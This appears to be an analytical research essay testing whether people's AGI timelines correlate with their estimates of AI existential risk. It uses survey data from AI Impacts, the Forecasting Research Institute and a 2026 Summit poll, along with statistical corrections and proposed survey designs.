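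Progress in many AI abilities and AI's near-term economic effects were not strong cruxes. These are among the developments most likely to change someone's timeline, so this result is some evidence against a strong version of the timeline-driven account. But participants were predicting their own reactions, and how they actually react in 2030 may differ. Direct conditional forecasts, in which people give a risk for each possible arrival date, would be better evidence.

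The worried participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power. An answer that one group considers very important might therefore not change the other group's mind.

### Disagreements between podcast guests

The 22 participants discussed their premises at length, but famous optimists and pessimists rarely do so with each other. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) offers a way to compare their premises without bringing them together. The September 2026 version covers the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and company leaders. Two AI models extracted the guests' arguments about AI and split them into premises, and a third model combined the results. Two human coders checked the arguments of a sample of 30 speakers.

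On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They compared each optimistic conclusion with the pessimistic conclusions of other speakers, and judged that 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. For each of those pairs, they looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences.

On average, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 25.7% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11.1% about values. Current facts made up 38.6% of the premises, about twice their share of the root disagreements. The guests mostly agreed about the state of AI when they spoke, but disagreed about how it would develop and what would follow.

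The 25.7% covers disagreements about every kind of forecast, so it doesn't measure how much disagreement comes from timelines alone. LeCun and Yampolskiy's main disagreement about forecasts was whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up. LeCun thought it would, while Yampolskiy expected AI to keep improving and eventually rewrite its own code. They also disagreed about whether good AIs could make a disaster recoverable, and whether people's past success in developing countermeasures was relevant to a danger that might allow no second chance. The first disagreement is about speed and the other two are about recovery, so LeCun could bring his AGI forecast forward to 2030 and still hold all three of his positions.

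Ten speakers based an optimistic conclusion on the claim that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence. If they meant it, their optimism depended at least partly on timelines, and evidence of a faster path should worry them. Six other optimistic arguments relied on the idea that AI lacks the drives evolution gave animals because people design it. Someone who believes that can expect AGI next year without being alarmed.

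These percentages are a poor measure of how experts think. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker hadn't stated and the models had inferred. Fridman chose the guests, and opponents had no chance to correct each other. The study is more useful for finding premises to ask about than for measuring how much each one matters.

### What one person's case can establish

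In 2008, the political scientists Jason Seawright and John Gerring published a guide to choosing cases for close study. They called a case "deviant" if it was surprising given a general theory, and recommended such cases mainly for finding explanations that the theory had left out. An exception like Kurzweil is useful in this way. We can't judge how strong the link is from his optimism, but his reasons for it may suggest a belief that researchers should be measuring.

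Comparing premises can also show that a combination of views is coherent. The engineer gave APS systems a 90% chance of arriving by 2070 and put the overall risk at 2%, which is roughly what the six answers multiply to. The 10% for high-impact failures may seem far too low, but it doesn't contradict the early timeline. Expecting AI soon therefore doesn't logically commit a person to a high risk estimate.

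The superforecasters' answer on disempowerment lowered their estimate relative to Carlsmith's more than their answer on any other premise. A researcher could examine that premise next by asking a larger group for their timelines, their overall risk estimates, and the chance that people would stop a dangerous AI before it took over. If people with earlier timelines gave higher risk estimates than others who answered the last question similarly, a belief in society's ability to respond might have been hiding the link. If they didn't, the researcher would need to try another premise.

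One case can't show how many people share the offsetting belief, or whether that belief kept the person's risk estimate low. Someone might expect AGI soon, feel hopeful by temperament, and only later find arguments about competing AIs and good regulation. Those arguments could be coherent and sincerely held even though they didn't produce the estimate.

Even among Carlsmith's careful reviewers, some seem to have had overall estimates that didn't simply follow from their premises. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Ben Garfinkel wrote that he was surprised when his answers multiplied to only 0.4%, as he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He attributed the gap partly to the "multiple-stage fallacy", the idea that splitting a risk into many steps leads people to underestimate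 it. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland similarly worried that the report's structure pushed readers towards low estimates.

Aschenbrenner's review has a different mismatch. He said he disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about whether people could correct AI's failures and whether the result would be a catastrophe. In his numbers, these disagreements lower his risk estimate relative to Carlsmith's by factors of 2 and 1.9. His later timeline lowers it by a factor of 2.6, more than either disagreement. He may have meant only that those two were the most interesting parts of the argument, but someone who read only his explanation would underestimate how much his timeline contributed.

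People may also have reasons that don't appear in their arguments. For both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues thought participants would probably treat such a change as a sign of important new evidence, but it could also reflect pressure to agree with colleagues. The Institute also noticed possible personality differences, since the sceptics were more likely to finish tasks on time and spent longer on each question. Koçak and colleagues say that the reasoning a podcast guest expresses may differ from the private reasoning behind their opinion.

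A better test of a stated reason is whether the person's risk estimate changes when the premise does. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the 2023 study, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. We would expect this if their views of society's response affected their estimates. But this is still their own explanation, and they gave it after changing their minds.

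## Testing the link across many people

Comparing premises can explain why two people disagree about AI risk, but it takes a survey to find out whether people with earlier timelines generally give higher risk estimates. Many surveys of AI experts leave that open even when they ask about both. In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers about AGI and its dangers. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, says that about 47% thought AGI already existed or would within two years, and about 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. These totals would be the same whether all of the worried researchers were in the early group or none were, so they don't show whether the two views are linked.

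To test the link, researchers have to pair each person's timeline with their own risk estimate and define AGI tightly. Cybernews defined it as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, and 22% of respondents thought we already had it. People who believe AGI has arrived without a disaster have a reason for calm that people with later timelines lack, so a loose definition could weaken or even reverse the link.

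Who received the survey also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean risk estimate of 50.5%, while AI researchers had given 16.2% on a nearly identical question. AI Impacts defined more clearly who could take part. According to its *FAQ*, staff wrote to every author they could reach from six leading AI publication venues, offered payment, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% took part in 2023.

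Finally, as with any test of the population claim, the respondents' timelines need to vary.

### What the Summit survey found

The 59 respondents to the February 2026 survey work on existential risk and agreed to share their answers. All attended the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. Their median year for AGI was 2033, and their median estimate of the risk before 2100 was 25%. The correlation between the two answers was −0.25, which the organisers described as weak and noisy.

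Timelines therefore account for only about 6% of the variation in these risk estimates, and the margin of error is wide with so few people. The usual way to calculate it is to convert the correlation r to a quantity z whose sampling error is close to a bell curve:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

Here z is −0.255 and its standard error is 0.134. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval for the correlation of roughly −0.48 to 0.01. That range includes a fairly strong link and, just barely, no link. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of this size at the usual significance level, the organisers would have needed about 123 respondents. With 59, their chance was slightly under 50%.

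The result is still some evidence. It is about 6 times as likely if the true correlation is −0.25 than if there is no link, and about 11 times as likely if the true correlation is −0.25 than if it is −0.5. So the survey is stronger evidence against a strong link among people like these than against there being no link. But a single answer can matter a lot in a group this small. If someone who expected AGI in 2045 had put the risk at 60% instead of 5%, the correlation would have been about 0.1 closer to zero.

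A weak correlation can also go with large differences in risk estimates. The attendees' risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points. The middle half of their AGI dates ran from 2031 to 2036, which suggests a standard deviation of about four years. The average difference in risk for each year of difference in timelines is then

0.25 × 24.2 / 4 ≈ 1.5 percentage points

This slope is steeper than the one point a year that McAleese guessed. The risk estimates of two attendees whose timelines were ten years apart would differ by about 15 points on average. The correlation is low because attendees' risk estimates vary so much for other reasons, while their timelines vary little. The slope is as uncertain as the correlation, with an interval from zero to about 3 points a year. It describes differences between people, not what happens when one person changes their mind.

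The wording of the risk question may have weakened the link. It covered catastrophes from any cause, and one attendee was thinking mostly of dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Attendees also disagreed about what counted as disempowerment. One excluded futures in which human preferences still had a major influence, even without humans as they exist today. Such differences make the risk estimates vary for reasons that have little to do with when AGI arrives.

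The 2100 deadline probably had little effect. Everyone gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2045, which leaves 55 years for a catastrophe. If the link is real, the deadline can't explain much of it.

### Who was invited, and how much they disagreed

When the organisers published the results online, several readers objected to the sample. One said that the organisers had heavily selected attendees for agreement with a particular cluster of ideas, which he thought covered perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He added that the reading list had promoted memos by prominent people from that cluster. One organiser agreed that the event selected for such views but doubted that the memos had much effect on the answers, since many people had probably completed the survey before reading them.

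Another reader listed five groups whose views differ from that cluster's, including campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers, and people at Anthropic. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented. A third reader pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to make a career in AI safety, so the meeting would attract people with early timelines as well as high risk estimates.

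These objections clearly apply to the medians, but their effect on the correlation is harder to work out. If people could get invited either for expecting AGI soon or for being very worried, the link would look weaker at the Summit than in the wider field, for the same reason that fame can hide it. If the organisers favoured people who held both views, the link would look stronger.

The middle half of the Summit attendees' dates spans only five years. One reader estimated from a chart of the 2023 AI Impacts survey that the middle half of researchers' dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to some time after 2120. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain a gap that large. Although the attendees agreed far more about timelines, the spread of risk estimates was almost the same in the two groups, with a standard deviation of 24.2 points at the Summit and 23.0 among the 1,321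 researchers whose answers Kauk used.

There is a standard correction for a narrow range. If timelines in a wider group are u times as spread out, and nothing else about the relationship changes, the correlation in that group should be

r_wide = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Doubling the spread would strengthen the Summit's correlation from −0.25 to −0.46, and quadrupling it would give −0.72. Anyone who believes the link is strong could therefore argue that the Summit survey greatly understates it.

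But the correction assumes that risk keeps falling at the same rate as timelines get longer, which is impossible because risk can't fall below zero. The average attendee put the risk at 34% and expected AGI in 2034. At 1.5 points a year, the estimate would reach zero for someone who expected AGI in about 2057, and many AI researchers expect full automation later than that. The same assumptions imply that the group with four times the spread in timelines should have a standard deviation of about 34 points in its risk estimates. Yet the AI researchers' risk estimates were slightly less spread out than the Summit attendees', even though their timelines varied far more. The attendees' narrow range of timelines probably does hide part of the link, but the formula doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

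### Surveys of AI researchers

In November 2022, the researcher Jeffrey Heninger made a quick check of that year's AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers. He compared answers to three pairs of questions. In the pair that tests the link directly, respondents estimated the probability that human-level AI would arrive within ten years and the probability that people would lose control of it and go extinct. The answers didn't look correlated to him in any of the three pairs. He wasn't sure whether this meant that respondents had thought through each question separately or had no consistent picture of the future.

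This is weak evidence against a modest link. Heninger gave no correlation coefficient, and a correlation of 0.25 is hard to see in a plot, since it leaves 42 exceptions in every 100 people instead of the 50 expected with no link. The median researcher in 2022 expected human-level AI in 2059, so most researchers probably gave it a low chance of arriving within ten years. Their answers would then have been close together, which creates the same problem as the narrow range at the Summit.

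The comparison may also have included few people. AI Impacts shows most of its questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so it can ask more questions and try several wordings. If half of the 738 respondents in 2022 saw one of Heninger's two questions and a quarter saw the other, only about 92 would have seen both.

The 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, allows a much better test. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced open-source tools that Tom Adamczewski wrote for analysing it. His report, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, is about the best way to combine the researchers' dates, but he published the source data with the code, so anyone could match each person's timeline with their risk estimate. If half of the 1,321 people who answered the basic risk question had also received a suitable question about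 dates, the margin of error on a weak correlation would be about ±0.08, which is easily small enough to tell −0.25 from zero.

The analyst would have to keep answers about tasks separate from answers about occupations. Pooling them would make some people appear to have long timelines only because of the question they happened to get.

The next round of the survey, published in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, also asked about both timelines and risk. It reports the two sets of answers separately. Across three versions of the risk question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more, so they disagree widely about risk, and differences in timelines could explain some of that. But researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts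 finds people to survey. If these researchers expect AGI earlier than others do, including too few of them narrows the range of timelines in the sample.

AI Impacts reports one comparison between groups that fits the link between shorter timelines and higher risk estimates. In 2023, researchers who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected human-level AI earlier than the others and gave a higher median risk. The difference in risk estimates could have nothing to do with timelines, because education, employers and public debate about AI also differ between regions. The same pattern might not appear among individuals within each region.

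The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked its panels about both AI timelines and AI risk. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that the Institute asked in the same season about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Testing whether people who gave earlier dates also gave higher risks would require their individual answers, not just the three group medians.

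### What a correlation would show

If one of these larger surveys found a clear correlation, the reason might be that early timelines make people more worried, as in the timeline-driven account, but there are at least three other explanations.

One possible explanation for the link is a shared cause. Heninger became interested in this after reading a survey of climate experts, published by Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger in 2019. Experts who expected severe damage and had little confidence in efforts to cut emissions were more opposed to geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. He thought this was backwards, since people who expect the usual methods to fail should be more open to alternatives. He guessed that each expert had a general feeling about how bad the situation was and answered every question from it. He called this a "general factor of doom".

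Heninger suspected that something similar happens with AI. He listed nine questions, on subjects such as timelines, how suddenly AI will improve and how hard it is to govern, and said it would be surprising if people's answers to all of them were correlated. A future could easily be alarming in some ways and reassuring in others. He suggested randomly choosing a gloomy or hopeful answer to each question and trying to write a plausible story that fits. There are 512 combinations, but people who answer from a general feeling would mostly choose all gloomy or all hopeful answers.

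Kokotajlo replied that timelines, takeoff speed and p(doom) *ought* to be heavily correlated, and that he was surprised they weren't more so. One reason was that short timelines and fast takeoffs both leave less time to prepare. He also expected timelines and takeoff speed to be correlated because both depend on how much computing power it takes to train AGI. If it takes more, AGI arrives later and AI improves more gradually before then. A gradual takeoff also tends to bring AGI sooner, because useful AI starts speeding up research earlier, but he thought this effect was weaker.

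Another commenter agreed that some gloomy views have a common source, such as the belief that current research will lead to AGI by default and with little warning, but said this belief doesn't explain why the same people also think governments can't coordinate. Kokotajlo largely agreed. He said these further views should be only mildly correlated with timelines, and that measuring the actual correlation would show how much people rely on a general factor.

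This makes Heninger's idea easier to test. There are good reasons for timelines and risk estimates to be correlated, so that correlation isn't evidence of bias. A correlation between timelines and something unrelated, such as the risk of nuclear war, would be more suspicious. Even then, a pattern that seems to come from mood can have a sensible explanation. For example, commenters pointed out that climate experts may see geoengineering as a rival to cutting emissions. Someone who expects severe climate damage could consistently oppose geoengineering if they think emission cuts are vital and that geoengineering would give governments an excuse to avoid them.

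Familiarity with AI safety could also be a shared cause. In his survey, Field found that people who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation) were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks, with a correlation of −0.23. If familiarity were as strongly correlated with early timelines, it would produce a correlation of only about 0.05 (0.23 × 0.23) between timelines and risk. Familiarity is even less likely to explain the Summit result, because almost everyone there would have known such ideas well. AI Impacts also found that researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median risk as everyone else.

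A second explanation is reverse causation, in which worry shortens people's timelines. Someone who is afraid of AI may follow the news closely, see many new results and conclude that AGI is near, while a colleague who isn't worried may pay less attention and keep an older forecast.

Field randomly assigned his respondents one of four readings, which came close to an experimental test of the direction of cause between timelines and risk estimates. One reading was an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a vivid near-future scenario, and another was a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI. Concern rose slightly overall, but not by enough to rule out chance, and people responded similarly to the different readings. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 per reading. Comparing two groups that small would reliably detect only a difference of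 about one point or more on Field's five-point scale. He also didn't ask which year people expected AGI, so we can't tell whether the scenario changed anyone's timeline.

The third explanation is that people sort themselves into communities. Someone might join the AI safety field because she is worried, and then pick up short timelines from her colleagues. Someone else might join a university department where people consider both AGI and its dangers remote. The two views would then be correlated across the population, even if neither affected the other.

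Field's data show how much a small community can add to a correlation. About ten of his respondents were AI safety researchers, most of whom he recruited through the Cambridge fellowship that supported his survey. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.86 for the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about, while academics averaged 3.18. For the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, the safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27. Even if answers to the two statements were unrelated within each profession, the difference between the safety researchers and the other respondents would produce a correlation of about 0.12 in the whole sample.

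### Questions that would separate the explanations

A survey could distinguish these explanations better by asking more than two questions. The table lists some that would help, including one that tests the timeline-driven explanation.

| Explanation | Extra question | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| General factor of doom | How likely are catastrophes that don't involve AI? | People with early AI timelines also give high estimates for unrelated dangers |
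| Familiarity with safety ideas | A short test of knowledge, instead of a self-rating | The link mostly disappears among people who know equally much |
| Worry shortens timelines | The same two questions again a year later | People who were more worried at the start shorten their timelines more |
| Sorting into communities | Where do you work, and what did you believe before you joined? | There is a link between communities but little within them, and people adopt their colleagues' views after joining |
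| Timelines raise risk estimates | How high is the risk if AGI arrives in 2030, and if it arrives in 2060? | The same person gives a higher risk for 2030 |

No single row is decisive. For example, people who became worried years ago may misremember which belief came first. The Summit survey's risk question covered every cause, so its results can't be used to separate fear of AI from general pessimism.

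An analyst with these extra answers would usually adjust for them, which means comparing people who gave similar answers to the extra question. To keep the signs simple, we can again measure how early a person's timeline is instead of its year. If T is earliness, R is the risk estimate and M is the extra variable, the correlation that remains after adjustment is

(r_TR − r_TM × r_RM) / √[(1 − r_TM²)(1 − r_RM²)]

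Suppose M is general pessimism and has a correlation of 0.5 with each of T and R. If the correlation between T and R is 0.25, the numerator is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0. The link disappears, as it should if pessimism produced all of it.

Now suppose M is the belief that the world won't be ready for AGI, and all three correlations are the same as before. Adjusting for M again makes the link disappear. But this time the early timeline may have caused the belief. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 has good reason to think governments won't be ready, and that may be why she gives a high risk estimate. In that case, the analyst would have removed the effect they were looking for and wrongly concluded that timelines don't matter.

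The three correlations can't show which of these cases holds. Before adjusting for M, the analyst has to decide whether it could result from the person's timeline. Beliefs about preparation, regulation and the time available for alignment research probably do, at least partly, while pessimism about nuclear war probably doesn't.

Researchers can also adjust for too little, because survey questions measure attitudes imperfectly. If half of the variation in people's pessimism scores were random noise, the correlations of 0.5 would fall to about 0.35. The adjusted correlation between timelines and risk estimates would be about 0.14, even though pessimism fully explained the original link.

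Whether to adjust for a person's workplace is especially hard to decide. Her colleagues may have taught her both her timeline and her risk estimate, in which case adjusting is right. But she may have taken a job in AI safety because she expected AGI soon, or because she was already worried about AI risk. If either reason is enough to draw people into the field, looking only at AI safety staff can distort the link, just as looking only at famous people can.

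It is safer to adjust for things settled before people formed views about AGI, such as where they studied. AI Impacts already collects this, so an analyst could look for the link separately among researchers who did their first degrees in Asia and among those who did them in Europe or the United States. If people with earlier timelines gave higher risk estimates within each group, differences between the regions couldn't be the whole explanation.

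## Testing the account within the same people

Even a perfectly adjusted survey compares different people. The timeline-driven account is about one person, whose risk estimate should rise if she comes to expect AGI sooner. Comparing people with different timelines can show the opposite relationship from following one person as her timeline changes.

The methodologist Ellen Hamaker illustrates this with typing. Faster typists make fewer mistakes than slower ones because they have had more practice. But any typist who speeds up beyond her usual pace makes more mistakes. Someone who looked only at the differences between typists might wrongly advise one who makes many mistakes to type faster.

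Timelines could work the same way, as in the earlier example of technology enthusiasts who expected AGI early and gave low risk estimates, although the early date had raised each person's estimate. We can write a person's risk estimate at any moment as

risk estimate = personal baseline + b × earliness of timeline + everything else

where the baseline covers lasting traits such as temperament, and b is the effect that the account predicts. When we compare two people, we mix b with the difference between their baselines. When we compare a person with herself, the baseline cancels:

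change in risk estimate = b × change in earliness + change in everything else

Researchers can make this comparison by asking people to suppose different dates, by waiting for their timelines to change, or by changing their timelines in an experiment.

### Supposing different arrival dates

The easiest method is to ask each person how likely a catastrophe is if AGI arrives in 2030, then ask again for 2040 and 2060. Eli Lifland, posting as elifland, collected such answers in *Forecasting thread* (2022) for five arrival periods, with no deadline for the catastrophe. His own answers produced the 50.45% total mentioned earlier.

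| AGI arrives | Lifland's risk if it does | His probability of arrival then |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 8% |
| 2030–2040 | 55% | 28% |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 25% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% |

The date of AGI affects his risk estimate only moderately. If he moved 20 points of probability from "after 2060" to 2025–2030, his probability of AGI by 2030 would rise from 9% to 29%, but his overall risk estimate would rise by only 3 points (0.20 × 15), to about 53%.

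Lifland reached these numbers by considering how humanity might succeed. He thought extra years would hardly help if alignment were fairly easy, and would help most if success depended on hard technical work. If success depended on governments and companies slowing AI down, he wasn't sure later arrival would help at all, because the developers leading a later race might not care about alignment.

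Most other readers' estimates fell more steeply. Counting what look like two pairs of duplicate accounts as one person each, there were 37 people, including Lifland, who gave a risk both for arrival in 2025–2030 and for arrival after 2060. Of these, 35 gave a higher risk for the earlier period. The median answer was 70% for 2025–2030 and 34% for after 2060, and the median drop between a person's two answers was 38 percentage points.

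Two of these forecasters resemble the hypothetical optimist and pessimist who swapped timelines earlier. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, put the risk at 12% if AGI arrives in 2025–2030 and 4% if it arrives after 2060. If she were certain that AGI would arrive before 2030 and Lifland were certain that it would arrive after 2060, her risk estimate would be 12% and his 45%, so both would look like exceptions.

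The 37 were not a random sample, even of forum readers, and many of them were very worried about AI. The thread's title was about how risk varies with timelines, which encouraged people to give different answers for different dates. The page also showed other people's forecasts, so some readers may have copied the general pattern. The questions didn't define AGI, and one reader asked which definition Lifland was using.

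Supposing something also differs from coming to believe it. A person who supposes that AGI arrives in 2028 may assume that current methods were enough to build it, and her answer will reflect what she thinks of those methods. She may also be wrong about how she would react if her timeline really changed.

### How much of the rise is just arithmetic

The best-known conditional forecasts come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which preceded the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. The tournament ran from June to October with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The organisers asked conditional questions about AI extinction only in a survey after the main tournament.

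| Median answer | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The organisers defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the economy as profoundly. Transformative AI meant a year in which world output was more than 15% above its previous peak. For the 2100 deadline, supposing either one raised the superforecasters' median by a factor of 4.4. (The 0.225% covers only those who answered the later survey. The median for all the superforecasters in the tournament was 0.38%.)

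A factor of 4.4 sounds like strong support for the timeline-driven account. But the superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, so the question asked them to treat something unlikely as certain. If x is their risk when AGI does *not* arrive by 2070, then

0.225% = 0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × x

and x is about 0.11%. Now suppose that AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, with a 1% risk each time. Then x would be 0.11% if, after no AGI by 2070, there was an 11% chance of it arriving between 2071 and 2100, early enough to cause an extinction before the deadline. That is quite believable for people who gave it 13% over the previous 48 years.

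The whole rise could therefore come from AGI arriving within the window. We would expect these answers from people who think a catastrophe by 2100 requires AGI by 2100, but the answers don't show whether those people also think less preparation makes AGI more dangerous. They do support the weaker, arithmetical form of the account. If the superforecasters doubled their chance of AGI by 2070 to 26% and kept the two conditional risks unchanged, their overall risk estimate would rise by about half, to 0.34%.

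Risk estimates also depend on how many years after AGI's arrival the question covers. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate tripled when the deadline moved from 2100 to 2200, while the experts' rose only from 6% to 7%. The superforecasters evidently expected most of the danger to come long after AGI. To isolate the effect of preparation, organisers would need to ask for the risk within a fixed period after arrival, such as 50 years, once for AGI in 2040 and once for AGI in 2070.

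These calculations treat medians as if they were one person's answers, and the questions didn't quite match. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI and counted a fall in population to below 5,000 as extinction, while the later survey question was about human extinction without a specified cause. Some participants also complained about careless answers. One recalled forecasters who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right.

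### Rapid progress in the expert panel

A newer source avoids some of these problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. The question about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population came from this panel, known as LEAP. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, for many of the questions in the same wave, the organisers also asked panelists to assume a particular speed of AI progress.

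Insider.gr reports median estimates from late spring 2026 of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe. The experts' medians were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, and the superforecasters' were 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. When the organisers told them to assume rapid progress, both groups' probabilities roughly doubled. Optimists and pessimists agreed that the risk would be much lower if AI developed slowly enough for society to adapt.

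If the experts' figure for 2100 was among those that doubled, it rose from 5% to about 10%, and the window explains less of this rise than it did in the tournament. The median expert already gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so making its arrival certain could raise a 5% risk only to about 6.3% (5% / 0.8). The rest of the rise would have to come from something else, such as less time to prepare or more years of living with AGI before 2100. However, the window could easily explain the doubling of the 2030 figure.

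The panel also provides a real case that resembles Hamaker's typists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047, three years before the median expert, if it comes before 2100. Yet the superforecasters' risk estimate was about half the experts'. Comparing the two groups would suggest that earlier timelines go with lower risk, but each group's risk estimate rose when its members assumed faster progress. The gap in dates is too small to make much of the reversal between groups, and the reversal doesn't count against what the panelists said about faster progress.

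Assuming rapid progress can also make people more hopeful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the next wave, whose forecasts suggested that rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy. Someone whose timeline shortens could therefore become more hopeful and also raise her risk estimate. If Kurzweil's optimism is partly about longer lives, we can learn little from it about whether his risk estimate depends on his timeline.

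However, a scenario of rapid progress differs from an arrival date, and the wording of the panel's scenario questions has caused confusion. The organisers asked what share of panelists would later say that the world most resembled each scenario. According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, they corrected their first report after critics pointed out that it presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. The average expert thought 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario for 2030, which is different from giving that scenario a 23% chance.

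### Waiting for timelines to change

People sometimes change their timelines, and researchers can then check whether their risk estimates changed too. This check doesn't depend on how well people can imagine believing something else. But news that changes someone's timeline often changes their other beliefs at the same time.

AI Impacts has the longest series of surveys. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that almost all the questions stayed the same between rounds. The dates below are the median forecasts for when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people.

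| Round | Median date | Years away | Median risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 10% |

Portfolio gives 2059 for the first round, while the 13-year shift that Sarma and colleagues report implies 2060. The 5% for 2022 is the median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction. The other two risk figures are for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, so the match between the first two rounds isn't exact.

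Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the date moved 13 years closer and the median risk stayed the same, which people sometimes cite against the account. In the latest round, the date moved another 5 years closer and the median risk doubled, which suggests the opposite. That works out to no effect in the first interval and one percentage point per year in the second. If McAleese's guess of one point a year had applied throughout, the median would have risen to about 18% in 2023. This is some evidence against an effect as steep as his, but a smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

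One reason is that people answer in round numbers. Suppose 49% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more and the rest put it at 5% or less, with enough answering exactly 5% to make that the median. If 2% of researchers then raise their answers from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, even though the other 98% haven't changed their minds. Smaller changes in belief may not move the median at all.

Something like this may have happened between 2023 and 2024. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, quotes the survey team as saying that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents in 2023 gave a risk above 10%, depending on the wording. In the next round, as already noted, 51% gave 10% or more. The thresholds differ slightly, which matters because many people answer exactly 10%. The average risk rose from 16.2% to 18.3%, much less than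 the median did. If we use averages, the second interval gives about 0.4 points for each year instead of 1.

The other problem is that different people answered each time. For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got replies from about 10%, and kept 1,580 respondents. Suppose that 45% of all researchers would have put the risk at 10% or more in both 2023 and 2024. If those researchers were 1.3 times as likely as their colleagues to reply in 2024, they would make up 51.5% of the respondents, and the median would move from 5% to 10% without anybody changing their mind.

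Even if the same people answered each round, researchers couldn't tell from two medians whether those who shortened their timelines were the ones who became more worried. They have to match each person's answers from one round to the next.

### What a panel can and cannot separate

LEAP is built for this kind of matching. The Forecasting Research Institute conducted the wave published in June 2026 between 20 April and 11 May. The median expert's date for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. These dates assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The organisers defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

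In this wave, the organisers repeated an earlier question for the first time. They asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, not when AGI would arrive, using a ten-level scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered the previous year, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Overall, 15% of participants raised their answers by more than one level and 11% lowered them by more than one.

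People's answers moved a lot in both directions beneath these averages, which is useful for testing the account. If it is right, people who came to expect more from AI sooner should have raised their risk estimates more than those who came to expect less. Testing this requires an AGI date and a risk estimate from the same people at two different times. The panel includes the right people, but it didn't ask the catastrophe question until one wave later.

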